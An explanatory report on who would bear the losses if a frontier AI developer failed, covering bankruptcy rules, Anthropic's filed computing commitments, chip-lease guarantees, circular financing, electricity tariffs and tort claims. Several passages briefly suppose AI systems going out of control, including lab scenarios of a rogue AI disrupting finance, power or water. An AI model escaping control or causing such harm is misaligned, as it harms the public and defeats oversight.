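# Who pays if a leading AI developer fails, and whether public backing can be avoided

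## What it means for a leading AI developer to fail, and when the failure is systemic

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It fails financially when it cannot pay its debts or meet its contracts. It can also fail through an accident, in which its system harms people or firms outside the company because of a malfunction, loss of control or misuse by a customer. Either kind of failure leaves a loss that somebody has to bear, and governments have sometimes done so. A bailout, or rescue, is public support that spares a failing firm, its lenders or its investors a loss. In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Fed official is asking*.

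The companies have grown very quickly. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, which took the figures from the S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. OpenAI, which is still private, had about $50 billion of annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at the end of November, and its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

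Anthropic's 2025 revenue is the only one of these numbers that comes from audited accounts. US securities rules require audited annual accounts in an S-1 but accept unaudited accounts for part of a year. OpenAI's revenue comes from unnamed people familiar with its business, and the two valuations are based on prices investors paid.

### Financial failure, accident, and how each can cause the other

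A developer can fail by going bankrupt, which may hurt only its investors and suppliers, or by doing great harm, even if it stays rich. But each kind of failure makes the other more likely.

Lawsuits over an accident can ruin a developer. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm its models cause. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* highlights Anthropic's concession that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Anthropic has already paid heavily in a case that didn't involve an accident, settling the copyright suit Bartz v. Anthropic for $1.5 billion, about a third of its 2025 revenue. It survived because investors were still eager to fund it, which they might not be after a deadly accident.

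Customers can do the same damage by leaving, without a lawsuit. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much its customers use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default. An imaginary developer might have $40 billion of yearly revenue and $36 billion of costs, nearly all of them fixed. If a scandal drives away a quarter of its business, revenue drops to $30 billion while costs barely move, and a $4 billion surplus becomes a shortfall of about $6 billion a year. An accident at another developer could also hurt its business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI system among the risks to its business.

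Financial trouble can also weaken safety. A firm that is short of cash cannot easily cut computing it has contracted to buy, so it has to cut staff and discretionary work. Safety testing, monitoring and security are partly discretionary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that added safety testing could affect its competitive position. Anthropic was acknowledging an incentive, which is far from evidence that any developer has dropped tests to save money.

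Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic looked close to financial failure in late 2026. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI said it ended the quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would cover about three years of losses at the same rate, but this rough estimate leaves out rising payments under its computing contracts and any growth in sales.

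### What bankruptcy does with a loss

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. Once the company's assets run out, the rest of the loss falls on its creditors. A secured creditor has a claim on a particular asset, the collateral, and is paid first from its value. Unsecured creditors have no such claim and share whatever remains. Suppliers with unpaid bills and people with claims for damages are usually unsecured.

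Suppose a developer fails with $20 billion of chips, which it has pledged to a lender, and $10 billion of other assets. It owes the lender $25 billion, its suppliers $20 billion and the victims of an accident $15 billion. The lender takes the chips and is still owed $5 billion, which brings the unsecured debts to $40 billion. Only the $10 billion of other assets is left to pay them, so the lender, suppliers and victims each get 25 cents per dollar of unsecured debt.

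| | Claim | Receives | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lender | $25bn | $21.25bn | $3.75bn |
| Suppliers | $20bn | $5bn | $15bn |
| Accident victims | $15bn | $3.75bn | $11.25bn |
| Shareholders | what remains | nothing | their stake |

(The example ignores legal fees and the claims, such as some wages and taxes, that the law puts ahead of ordinary unsecured debts.)

A bankrupt company can stay in business. In a liquidation, under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code, a trustee sells the company's assets and divides the money. In a reorganisation, under Chapter 11, the company keeps operating under a court's protection while its creditors agree to take less, often by swapping their claims for shares in the new company. The old shareholders usually get nothing in either case. Reorganisation makes sense when the business is worth more intact than its assets would fetch separately. If the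 developer in the example is worth $40 billion as a running company but its assets would sell for only $30 billion, breaking it up destroys $10 billion of value.

That $10 billion is a real loss. In a real loss something useful is gone, such as a working organisation, a factory's output during a power cut or somebody's health, whereas a transfer only changes who bears a loss or enjoys a gain. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 was a transfer. According to Financial Express, $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge, which arose because the company's valuation had risen and increased the value of notes and similar instruments linked to its shares. The investors who held them gained what Anthropic booked as a loss. Its operating loss of $693 million is a better guide to how much more it was consuming than it earned.

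A bailout initially shifts a loss from lenders or investors to taxpayers, without undoing the harm already done. The economic argument for one therefore rests on the further real losses it might prevent, which are largest when a failure is systemic.

### Three tests for a systemic failure

A failure is systemic when its losses spread well beyond the firm's own investors and customers and disturb the wider economy or essential services. Bank regulators had to turn that idea into something usable after the crisis of 2007–08. A common starting point is the *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, wrote for the G20 governments.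 They define a systemic event as a disruption to financial services that comes from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy. To identify the institutions that could cause one, they use three criteria:

- size, the volume of services that the institution provides
- interconnectedness, the links through which its distress makes distress elsewhere more likely
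- substitutability, the extent to which others could provide the same service if it failed.

Several researchers want to apply this approach to AI. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" for laboratories whose capabilities, concentration of computing or integration into other companies' products would make their failure or compromise consequential. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly suggests that an AI company's obligations should grow with its systemic importance. It bases this suggestion on the international scheme for the largest banks, which sorts them into five classes with rising capital requirements and keeps the top class empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

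The analogy with banks needs one adjustment. A bank's service is finance, so a bank that stops working disrupts finance directly. A failed AI developer can do harm in two separate ways, since its models may stop running and its unpaid debts may hurt its lenders and suppliers. One of these harms may meet the criteria for a systemic failure when the other does not.

On size, Anthropic said that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought it at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). That is evidence of wide use more than of dependence, since $100,000 is a trivial sum for a company of that size. The evidence for interconnectedness is better. Oracle and Nvidia count OpenAI as a major customer, and Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom were among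 the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its public offering. Some of these firms also supply Anthropic, so if it failed they would lose both an investment and a customer. Substitutability is the most disputed of the three. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht frames the problem as whether needing AI means needing OpenAI in particular.

IMF, BIS and FSB staff also warn against drawing a sharp line between systemic and harmless failures. A firm's systemic importance is a matter of degree and depends on conditions at the time. In a weak economy, the failure of a fairly unimportant firm can cause a general loss of confidence.

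A temporary outage is a disruption, but under their definition it is systemic only if it has serious consequences for the real economy, and a chatbot that goes down for an afternoon mostly delays work until the next morning. A fall in share prices is not systemic by itself, even if it causes a recession, because people can become poorer while every financial service keeps working. It becomes systemic if the losses weaken lenders so much that they cut credit. US share indexes were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, as Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, although no frontier developer had failed. A government may still want to stop a crash for electoral reasons, which Leicht thinks weigh heavily, but that motive is not evidence that a failure is systemic.

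### Four cases

The numbers in these cases are invented.

A start-up that has raised $1 billion runs out of money. Its customers reach its model over the internet, and within three weeks they have connected their software to a rival's. The investors lose their $1 billion, and the customers spend some engineering time on the switch. The failure is not systemic, because the firm was small, few others depended on its payments and its service was easy to replace. If dozens of similar firms failed in the same month, however, the combined effect could be systemic.

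A larger developer rents computing from four data-centre operators, each of which has borrowed $20 billion against the expected rent. Each operator receives $3 billion a year from the developer and owes its lenders $2.5 billion a year. If the developer stops paying and new tenants offer each operator only $1.8 billion, each falls $700 million a year short of its debt payments. The developer's users may hardly notice if a rival can serve them. The danger comes from the operators' combined $80 billion of debt, and how serious it is depends on who holds that debt. Many funds with small holdings could absorb the loss, but a few heavily exposed banks might have to stop lending to unrelated businesses, which would make the failure systemic.

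Leicht's reason to expect the milder outcome is that data centres and chips have other uses, and much of the spending in the AI boom consists of commitments to buy things that nobody has built yet. But he also finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry would survive OpenAI's failure. That weakens his first point, because new tenants for the data centres would have to come largely from that industry.

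In the third case, a model disappears overnight from the hospitals and banks that rely on it. The cause could be a bankruptcy, a court order or a dangerous defect, so the developer may still be solvent. The developer's revenue is a poor guide to how much harm the withdrawal does. A hospital that used the model to draft letters can go back to typing them, but a bank that used it to screen millions of payments for fraud cannot hire enough people by morning and must either hold the payments or let them through unchecked. A rival's model may be on sale the same day, but if the bank needs six weeks to test it, the bank has no substitute during that time. The withdrawal is systemic if enough banks are in that position at once.

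The last company has $600 billion of assets beyond its debts, and its system causes $100 billion of harm. It can pay in full and keep operating, so the accident does not make it fail financially. Whether the accident is systemic depends on what the system damaged. If ten million people each lose $10,000 to fraud, the result is terrible for them but not systemic, because payments still work. If the same $100 billion of harm comes from a region losing electricity for weeks, the event is systemic even though the company is sound. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts finance, telecommunications, power or water. A regulator who applied the bank criteria only to a developer's debts and contracts would miss the blackout.

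Few developers could comfortably pay $100 billion in damages. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, before it sold shares to the public, and damages of that size would have taken about three-quarters of it.

### How the public pays without a bailout

"The public" covers at least four groups, and losses reach them by different routes. One household can belong to all of them.

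Taxpayers lose when a failed company and its investors no longer make profits to tax. They also pay for the emergency services, medical care and unemployment benefits that follow an accident or a wave of bankruptcies, whether or not the government bails anyone out.

Electricity customers are exposed because a utility may build power lines and substations for a data centre and recover the cost through bills over decades. If the data centre closes early and its contract does not require the owner to pay the remaining cost, the regulator may let the utility spread that cost over its other customers. If $900 million were outstanding and three million households shared it equally, each would pay $300.

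Pension savers own shares and bonds through their funds, often without choosing the companies. Anthropic's listing made its shares available to these funds, and savers can also lose money if their funds invest in the developers' suppliers and lenders. A general fall in share prices hurts savers even if no developer fails.

Some victims never receive full compensation. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses "judgment-proofness" only for the way insolvency distorts a company's incentives by limiting what victims can recover through courts. In the bankruptcy example, the accident victims still had $11.25 billion of uncompensated losses after the company had paid out everything it owned. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic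 told the public little about the risks to everyone other than investors. Victims can go uncompensated even when the developer is solvent, if they cannot prove which system harmed them or if each has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

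## Who loses money when a developer cannot pay its debts

When a developer fails, its shareholders lose money first, and its creditors bear any losses the shareholders cannot absorb. The developer owes money to a cloud company, the cloud company owes money to the fund that financed its data centre, and the fund invests a pension scheme's savings. How far the losses spread depends on how much each can lose and still pay the next.

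### From the developer to its creditors

A hypothetical developer fails, and its assets sell for $80 billion. It owes $60 billion to secured lenders and $40 billion to holders of its unsecured bonds, which are tradable loans. Its cloud and chip suppliers claim another $160 billion for computing contracts it broke. The secured lenders take the first $60 billion. The remaining $20 billion has to cover $200 billion of unsecured claims, so the bondholders and suppliers recover 10 cents for each dollar they claim.

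| | Claim | Receives | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | $60bn | $60bn | nothing |
| Bondholders | $40bn | $4bn | $36bn |
| Suppliers | $160bn | $16bn | $144bn |
| Shareholders | what remains | nothing | their stake |

If the developer had also caused an accident, its victims would be claiming a share of the same $20 billion.

The suppliers can claim $160 billion even though they never delivered that much computing. US bankruptcy law lets a company reject a contract that neither side has finished performing, and the other side then gets an unsecured claim for damages. Those damages are roughly what the developer had promised to pay, less what the supplier can earn by renting the same capacity to somebody else. If the promised payments were worth $200 billion after running costs, and new customers will pay only $40 billion, the claim is $160 billion.

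The price that new tenants pay therefore affects both the suppliers and the other unsecured creditors. If the tenants pay $140 billion, the suppliers' claim shrinks to $60 billion, total unsecured debt falls to $100 billion, and unsecured creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar. The suppliers then receive $152 billion in total instead of $56 billion, and the bondholders get $8 billion instead of $4 billion. This better outcome is plausible if the developer failed through its own mistakes while demand for AI stayed strong, but much less plausible if it failed because customers wanted less AI.

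A developer that reorganises under Chapter 11 can also choose which contracts to keep. To keep one, it has to pay what it missed and go on paying in full. It would keep the contracts that are cheap and useful and reject those it signed when computing was expensive, so two suppliers with equally large contracts could lose very different amounts.

The bankruptcy code also limits a landlord's claim for a broken property lease to the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the remaining rent (capped at three years' rent), plus any rent already overdue. If a data-centre lease has 15 years left at $2 billion a year, the landlord loses $30 billion in promised rent but can claim only $4.5 billion. If creditors recover 10 cents on the dollar, it collects $450 million. The limit covers only real estate, so a company that leases out chips or sells cloud services can claim its full damages. Lawyers would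 fight over how the limit applies to contracts that combine property with chips or cloud services.

### From the supplier to its own lenders

Suppose one supplier had all the computing contracts in the example and no other business. It expected $200 billion but now gets $40 billion from new tenants and $16 billion from the bankruptcy, so it is $144 billion short.

The supplier had borrowed $110 billion to build its data centres, which left $90 billion of value for its owners. With only $56 billion coming in, the owners lose the whole $90 billion and the lenders lose $54 billion. If $60 billion of the borrowing came from a bank with first claim on the money, the bank gets $56 billion back and loses $4 billion. If the other $50 billion came from a private credit fund, which pools money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy people and lends it directly to companies, the fund loses all of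 it.

Whether the loss stops there depends on how much the fund borrowed relative to its assets. A fund with $200 billion of assets and $60 billion of bank loans would still have $150 billion after losing $50 billion, so it could repay the banks and its investors would bear the whole loss. A fund with $70 billion of assets and the same loans would have only $20 billion left, so its banks would lose $40 billion. A bank that had lent to both the supplier and the fund would lose money on both loans, and it might not have noticed that both borrowers depended on the same developer.

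If the supplier instead has another business worth $1 trillion, its owners lose $144 billion and its lenders lose nothing. The risk to banks therefore depends heavily on who the suppliers are.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed at least $518 billion in commitments to six partners over a decade. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that amount or had to pay it whether or not it used the computing, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic's amendment, filed on November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, listed a total of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts $70.7 billion of that in the year to September 2027. About half of the total, $451.6 billion,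 falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports the largest deals, using the slightly lower total of $895.4 billion from an amendment a week earlier.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161bn | equipment leases, binding unless a party defaults |
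| Google | at least $121.3bn to July 2033 | owed regardless of use |
| SpaceX's AI unit | up to $120.5bn | can end on 90 days' notice from March |
| Amazon | $110bn to April 2036 | owed regardless of use |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | owed regardless of use |
| Nscale | $44.6bn to 2033 | |
| Lambda | $41.3bn to 2034 | |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in the draft that CNA described.

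About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion may never fall due, because it depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, sites and regulatory approval, according to Infobae. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, on firmer terms. The total excludes possible payments of $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Infobae also lists $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips as omitted from the total, though this amount may overlap with those payments.

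A large spending commitment is not a sign of trouble if revenue grows to meet it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* also describes its current finances as sound, but raises concerns about the next few years, because Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

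We can estimate roughly how far Anthropic's revenue would have to fall short before it could not pay its debts. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, and raised about $116 billion after fees from share sales in November, for a total of about $248 billion. CNN Chile's figures also imply that its costs other than computing were about $21 billion a year. In addition to those costs, it owes $70.7 billion in the first year and then an average of $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

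If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace, the money would last almost exactly until the end of 2030. If revenue halved immediately and did not recover, the money would run out around the middle of 2029.

This crude estimate assumes that Anthropic honours every commitment, spreads the later payments evenly and raises no new money. It leaves out Anthropic's option to cancel some contracts, which makes its position look worse than it is, and the computing it has yet to order, which makes its position look better. Still, the estimate suggests that Anthropic's creditors face little risk from a bad quarter or two and more from a lasting fall in demand, when the computing would also be hardest to rent to anyone else.

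Less is public about OpenAI. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but that figure is a year old and came without the contract terms that a prospectus gives. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, and that Altman has said it will not happen this year. OpenAI also expects to share the costs of Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, according to CNA.

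### Vehicles that own the chips, and suppliers that guarantee them

Many of the chips a developer uses belong to someone else. Typically, banks and funds lend money to a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single deal. The vehicle buys the chips, leases them to the developer, and uses the rent to repay the lenders. If the developer stops paying, the vehicle takes the chips back. The developer never owned them, so they are not part of the $80 billion that its other creditors divide in the example above.

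The vehicle's lenders depend on the developer's rent and on the resale price of the chips. Both could collapse together, so lenders often want backing from a financially stronger party. In a deal announced on October 26, a new company is to buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with money from Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone. If Anthropic fails to pay its rent, Broadcom covers the gap between what the equipment sells for and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune article.

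Suppose $60 billion is outstanding when Anthropic defaults. Broadcom's promise means the lenders recover at least $43.5 billion from the equipment sale and Broadcom combined. If the equipment sells for $25 billion, Broadcom pays $18.5 billion and the lenders lose $16.5 billion. If it sells for $50 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the lenders lose $10 billion. Broadcom would owe the full $43.5 billion only if the equipment were worthless. That amount is close to the maximum of about $43 billion that UA.News gives.

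The resale price could well be low, because much of this equipment is built around Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, which fewer customers know how to use than Nvidia's. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that this makes them riskier to lease again, according to UA.News.

Broadcom has made other promises of this kind. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic. The vehicle owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If the two deals are separate, as they seem to be, Broadcom's guarantees could reach about $72 billion. Forkast points out that the senior notes, which are repaid first, rest on Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's. A lender who buys them is betting mainly that Broadcom will stay financially sound if Anthropic fails.

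That bet gets worse if Anthropic declines slowly. A March 2026 deal lets Anthropic cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. Broadcom, which guaranteed the leases, would then hold more of Anthropic's debt instead of receiving cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but UA.News reports that the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and Broadcom could then convert them at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year to Anthropic's costs while its sales were disappointing.

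Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that Nvidia also supports the financing of some large buyers of its chips. The company has reportedly promised to cover up to $118 billion. It would owe that much only if every deal failed and the collateral fetched nothing, so the likely loss is far smaller. But the deals might fail together. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, made a similar argument about Broadcom's guarantees. He thinks they may reduce the risk to each lender while concentrating it in the financial system as a whole.

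Losses could also reach people who never chose to finance a data centre, such as retired people who rely on annuities. Apollo and Blackstone arranged some of the chip-lease debt, according to Forkast, and Apollo owns Athene, an insurer that sells annuities. That ownership alone is not evidence that Athene bought any of the debt. If losses bankrupted an insurer, state guaranty associations would protect its annuity holders, up to $250,000 in most states. The associations raise that money from other insurers, and many states let those insurers deduct it from their taxes, so taxpayers would pay for part of the loss without any government having decided on a bailout.

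Some lenders will have bought credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. That moves the loss to whoever sold the swaps.

### Circular financing

AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity that should be worth more than $20 billion, according to CNA. People call such a deal circular financing, because the supplier gives its customer money that the customer can spend on the supplier's products. If Anthropic failed halfway through the supply deal, AMD would lose its investment of up to $5 billion and about $10 billion of future sales.

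Circular deals also make demand harder to judge. AMD's investors might treat $20 billion of orders as evidence of independent demand for its chips, when AMD itself put up as much as a quarter of the money. But suppliers have long financed their customers, and they may know better than a bank whether a customer will succeed. Buying a developer's shares is also less risky for the developer than lending to it, because it can go through a bad year without paying shareholders, while a missed interest payment could force it into bankruptcy.

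The argument depends on how much money comes from customers outside the circle. Anthropic looks healthy on this test for now. It took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing, so its customers more than paid for the computing it used. But its promises for later years depend on revenue it has yet to earn.

Amazon and Google are the most important members of the circle. They rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and offer rival models of their own. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* values their stakes at over $300 billion at the offer price. Both could still survive losing all of this. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's shares in Anthropic at about 5% of Amazon's own market value, and Google's at about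 4% of its parent Alphabet's. Amazon's figure rises to between 8.7% and 9.8% if it converts all its notes into shares. Losing its contract as well would cost Amazon an average of $11 billion a year in sales, but even the combined losses would barely affect its lenders.

Nscale and Lambda, which rent out AI computing, are more worrying because each has a contract worth over $40 billion with Anthropic and no business on Amazon's scale to fall back on. They are closer to the one-customer supplier in the example. TeraWulf, another data-centre company, has signed a twenty-year lease with Anthropic for about 401 megawatts of capacity at a campus in Kentucky, according to capefearadvisors.

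The totals across the industry are much larger. The IMF's stability report of October 2026 reportedly counted 14 circular deals, involving about $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. The European Central Bank's review of November 2026 reportedly found that eight firms had over $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations. Both sets of figures are unconfirmed, and neither measures how much anyone would lose. Adding the IMF's figures together would also count some money twice, because the promised revenue is supposed to repay the debt.

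A company can legitimately have large obligations that are not on its balance sheet. US accounting rules require it to record most long leases as liabilities, but only once the equipment is ready to use. Leased chips that arrive in 2028 appear only in the notes to the accounts until then. Anthropic's debt consists of $6.2 billion of convertible notes, all held by Amazon, according to CNN Chile. An investor who looked only at that debt would miss computing commitments about 145 times as large.

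### How electricity customers can end up paying

The $900 million of unrecovered costs in the earlier example could arise if the utility spent $1.5 billion on a power line and a gas plant, still had $1.3 billion to recover when the data centre closed, and found other users for capacity worth $400 million. The utility's other customers need not pay the whole amount, because the regulator can make its shareholders bear part of it.

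Where independent companies own the power plants, the owner of an unneeded plant bears the loss on it, though customers may still pay for the power lines. Developers can also arrange their own power supply. Observer mentions a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, of a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators. If a data centre closed, the owner or lenders of a generator that served only that data centre would bear the loss, and households would owe nothing for it.

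A data centre can stay open after the developer using it goes bankrupt. The utility's customer is often the company that owns the building, which will keep paying for electricity if it finds a new tenant. Households risk losing money if the building stays empty, which is most likely when many developers cut back at once.

Some regulators now make data centres pay for the capacity they reserve. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved such a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up period, a new data centre above 25 megawatts must pay each month for at least 85% of the electricity it said it would need, even if it uses less. Its owner must also show that it can afford this and pay an exit fee if it cancels the project. After the build-up period, a data centre that reserved 500 megawatts would pay for at least 425, even if it used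 only 200.

A minimum payment protects a utility well when a company wants to leave and can still pay, but it becomes just another unsecured claim if the company goes bankrupt. If the owner of a closed data centre owes $600 million in minimum payments and its unsecured creditors recover 10 cents on the dollar, the utility gets $60 million.

Collateral can reduce this loss. The utility can demand a cash deposit or a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if its client does not. If the owner had provided a $200 million letter of credit, the utility would collect that sum from the bank and another $40 million from the bankruptcy. Other customers or the utility's shareholders would still have to cover $360 million, down from $540 million. Only collateral for the whole $600 million would remove the loss, but it would tie up money that the owner could have spent on construction, and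 a utility with strict requirements may lose the project to a neighbouring state.

Contract length also matters, because a 12-year tariff cannot protect customers for the 30 or 40 years it takes to pay off a power line. A data centre can honour its full contract and still leave them with part of the line's cost.

Anthropic has offered to go further than most tariffs require. It said in February that it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, and that where it could not bring new generation online, it would cover the price increases its demand caused. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that Anthropic was still exploring what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres. Such a pledge is also worth little if the company goes bankrupt, unless it is in a contract backed by collateral. The same article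 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees US electricity transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators in June 2026 to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users.

### Who holds Anthropic's shares

Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares, only about 8% of the company, at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. Amazon holds 14.7%, Google 13.7%, and the seven founders together about 10%, according to The Korea Times.

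Shareholders had less to lose on the first day than the $2 trillion valuation suggests. Observer valued Anthropic at $1.02 trillion by multiplying the shares outstanding by $78, the top of the original price range. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* gave about $1.4 trillion at the same price, presumably because it also counted shares that could be issued for staff options and convertible notes. Stan reported a first-day closing price of just over $97, at which the shares outstanding were worth about $1.3 trillion.

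Most of that is paper gains. Including the listing and the accompanying private sale, investors have put roughly $260 billion into Anthropic. Menlo Ventures, an early backer, invested about $1 billion and holds a stake worth $14 billion. If Anthropic failed, most of Menlo's loss would be gains it had never cashed in, while someone who bought shares on the first day of trading would lose savings. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth $280 million at the offer price, and kept over 98% of their holdings.

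Small investors bought shares at the listing. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the offering was for them, which would be nearly $19 billion of shares.

Many more people will own Anthropic shares through index funds. Once an index provider adds Anthropic, every fund that tracks the index has to buy its shares. Providers usually count only the shares that the public can trade, which keeps the first purchases small. The funds will have to buy more as other holders become free to sell. Amazon, for instance, cannot sell its shares for the next six months to a year, according to Asianet Newsable.

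A saver with $50,000 in a fund that has put 2% of its money into Anthropic would have $1,000 at stake. She probably owned a little of Anthropic before the fund invested in it, because Amazon holds a stake. If 4% of the fund is in Amazon, her $2,000 of Amazon shares includes about $100 of Anthropic. Her larger indirect risk is that Anthropic's failure would lower the share prices of Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom by far more than their stakes in it are worth.

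These shareholders would bear the losses with little say over the risks. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects the majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes.

### What the filings leave out

Investors in Anthropic learned the size of its commitments less than three weeks before its shares began trading, when the company filled in its table of contractual obligations on November 2. The table had been blank in the first confidential filing, five confidential amendments and the public version of October 26, according to The National Law Review.

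Even the completed table does not show who would lose money. The seven suppliers that Infobae lists account for about $644 billion, which leaves some $250 billion without a named recipient. The total also does not show how a bankruptcy court would treat each contract. The National Law Review puts purchase commitments at $320 billion, so most of the rest is presumably leases, and a landlord with a capped claim could recover far less than a company that leases out chips.

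The vehicles are even harder to trace. capefearadvisors had to piece together the one with $35 billion of debt from the filings of four other companies. Those filings can show who guaranteed the debt, but a private credit fund does not have to disclose publicly which notes it bought, and its own investors may see only a broad category such as "technology". A bank regulator can ask each bank about its loans to data centres. But to discover that the bank in the earlier example had lent to both the supplier and the fund behind it, the regulator would also need the fund's accounts.

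Anthropic's shareholders will become easier to trace. Its prospectus names only Amazon and Google as large outside holders, because the company did not have to name investors with less than 5% unless they were selling shares. Large US investment managers must report their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so the first broad list of Anthropic's shareholders at the end of 2026 should appear by mid-February 2027. There is no similar list of lenders to Anthropic's suppliers.

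## Who pays when a developer's system harms outsiders

A lender can charge a developer more interest for the risk of failure, and a shareholder can sell. Someone who loses electricity or savings because of a developer's system never agreed to the risk and earned nothing for bearing it. To make the developer pay, that person needs a legal claim, proof, and a defendant with money. Otherwise the loss falls on the victim, the victim's insurer or the state.

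### How a loss reaches the developer

Most outsiders would sue under tort law, which lets people claim for harm even if they have no contract with whoever caused it. The usual claim is negligence, where the victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the harm as a result. A developer that skipped a safety test can argue that its rivals skip it too, but a court may find the whole industry careless, as an American court did in 1932 with tugboat owners who carried no radios.

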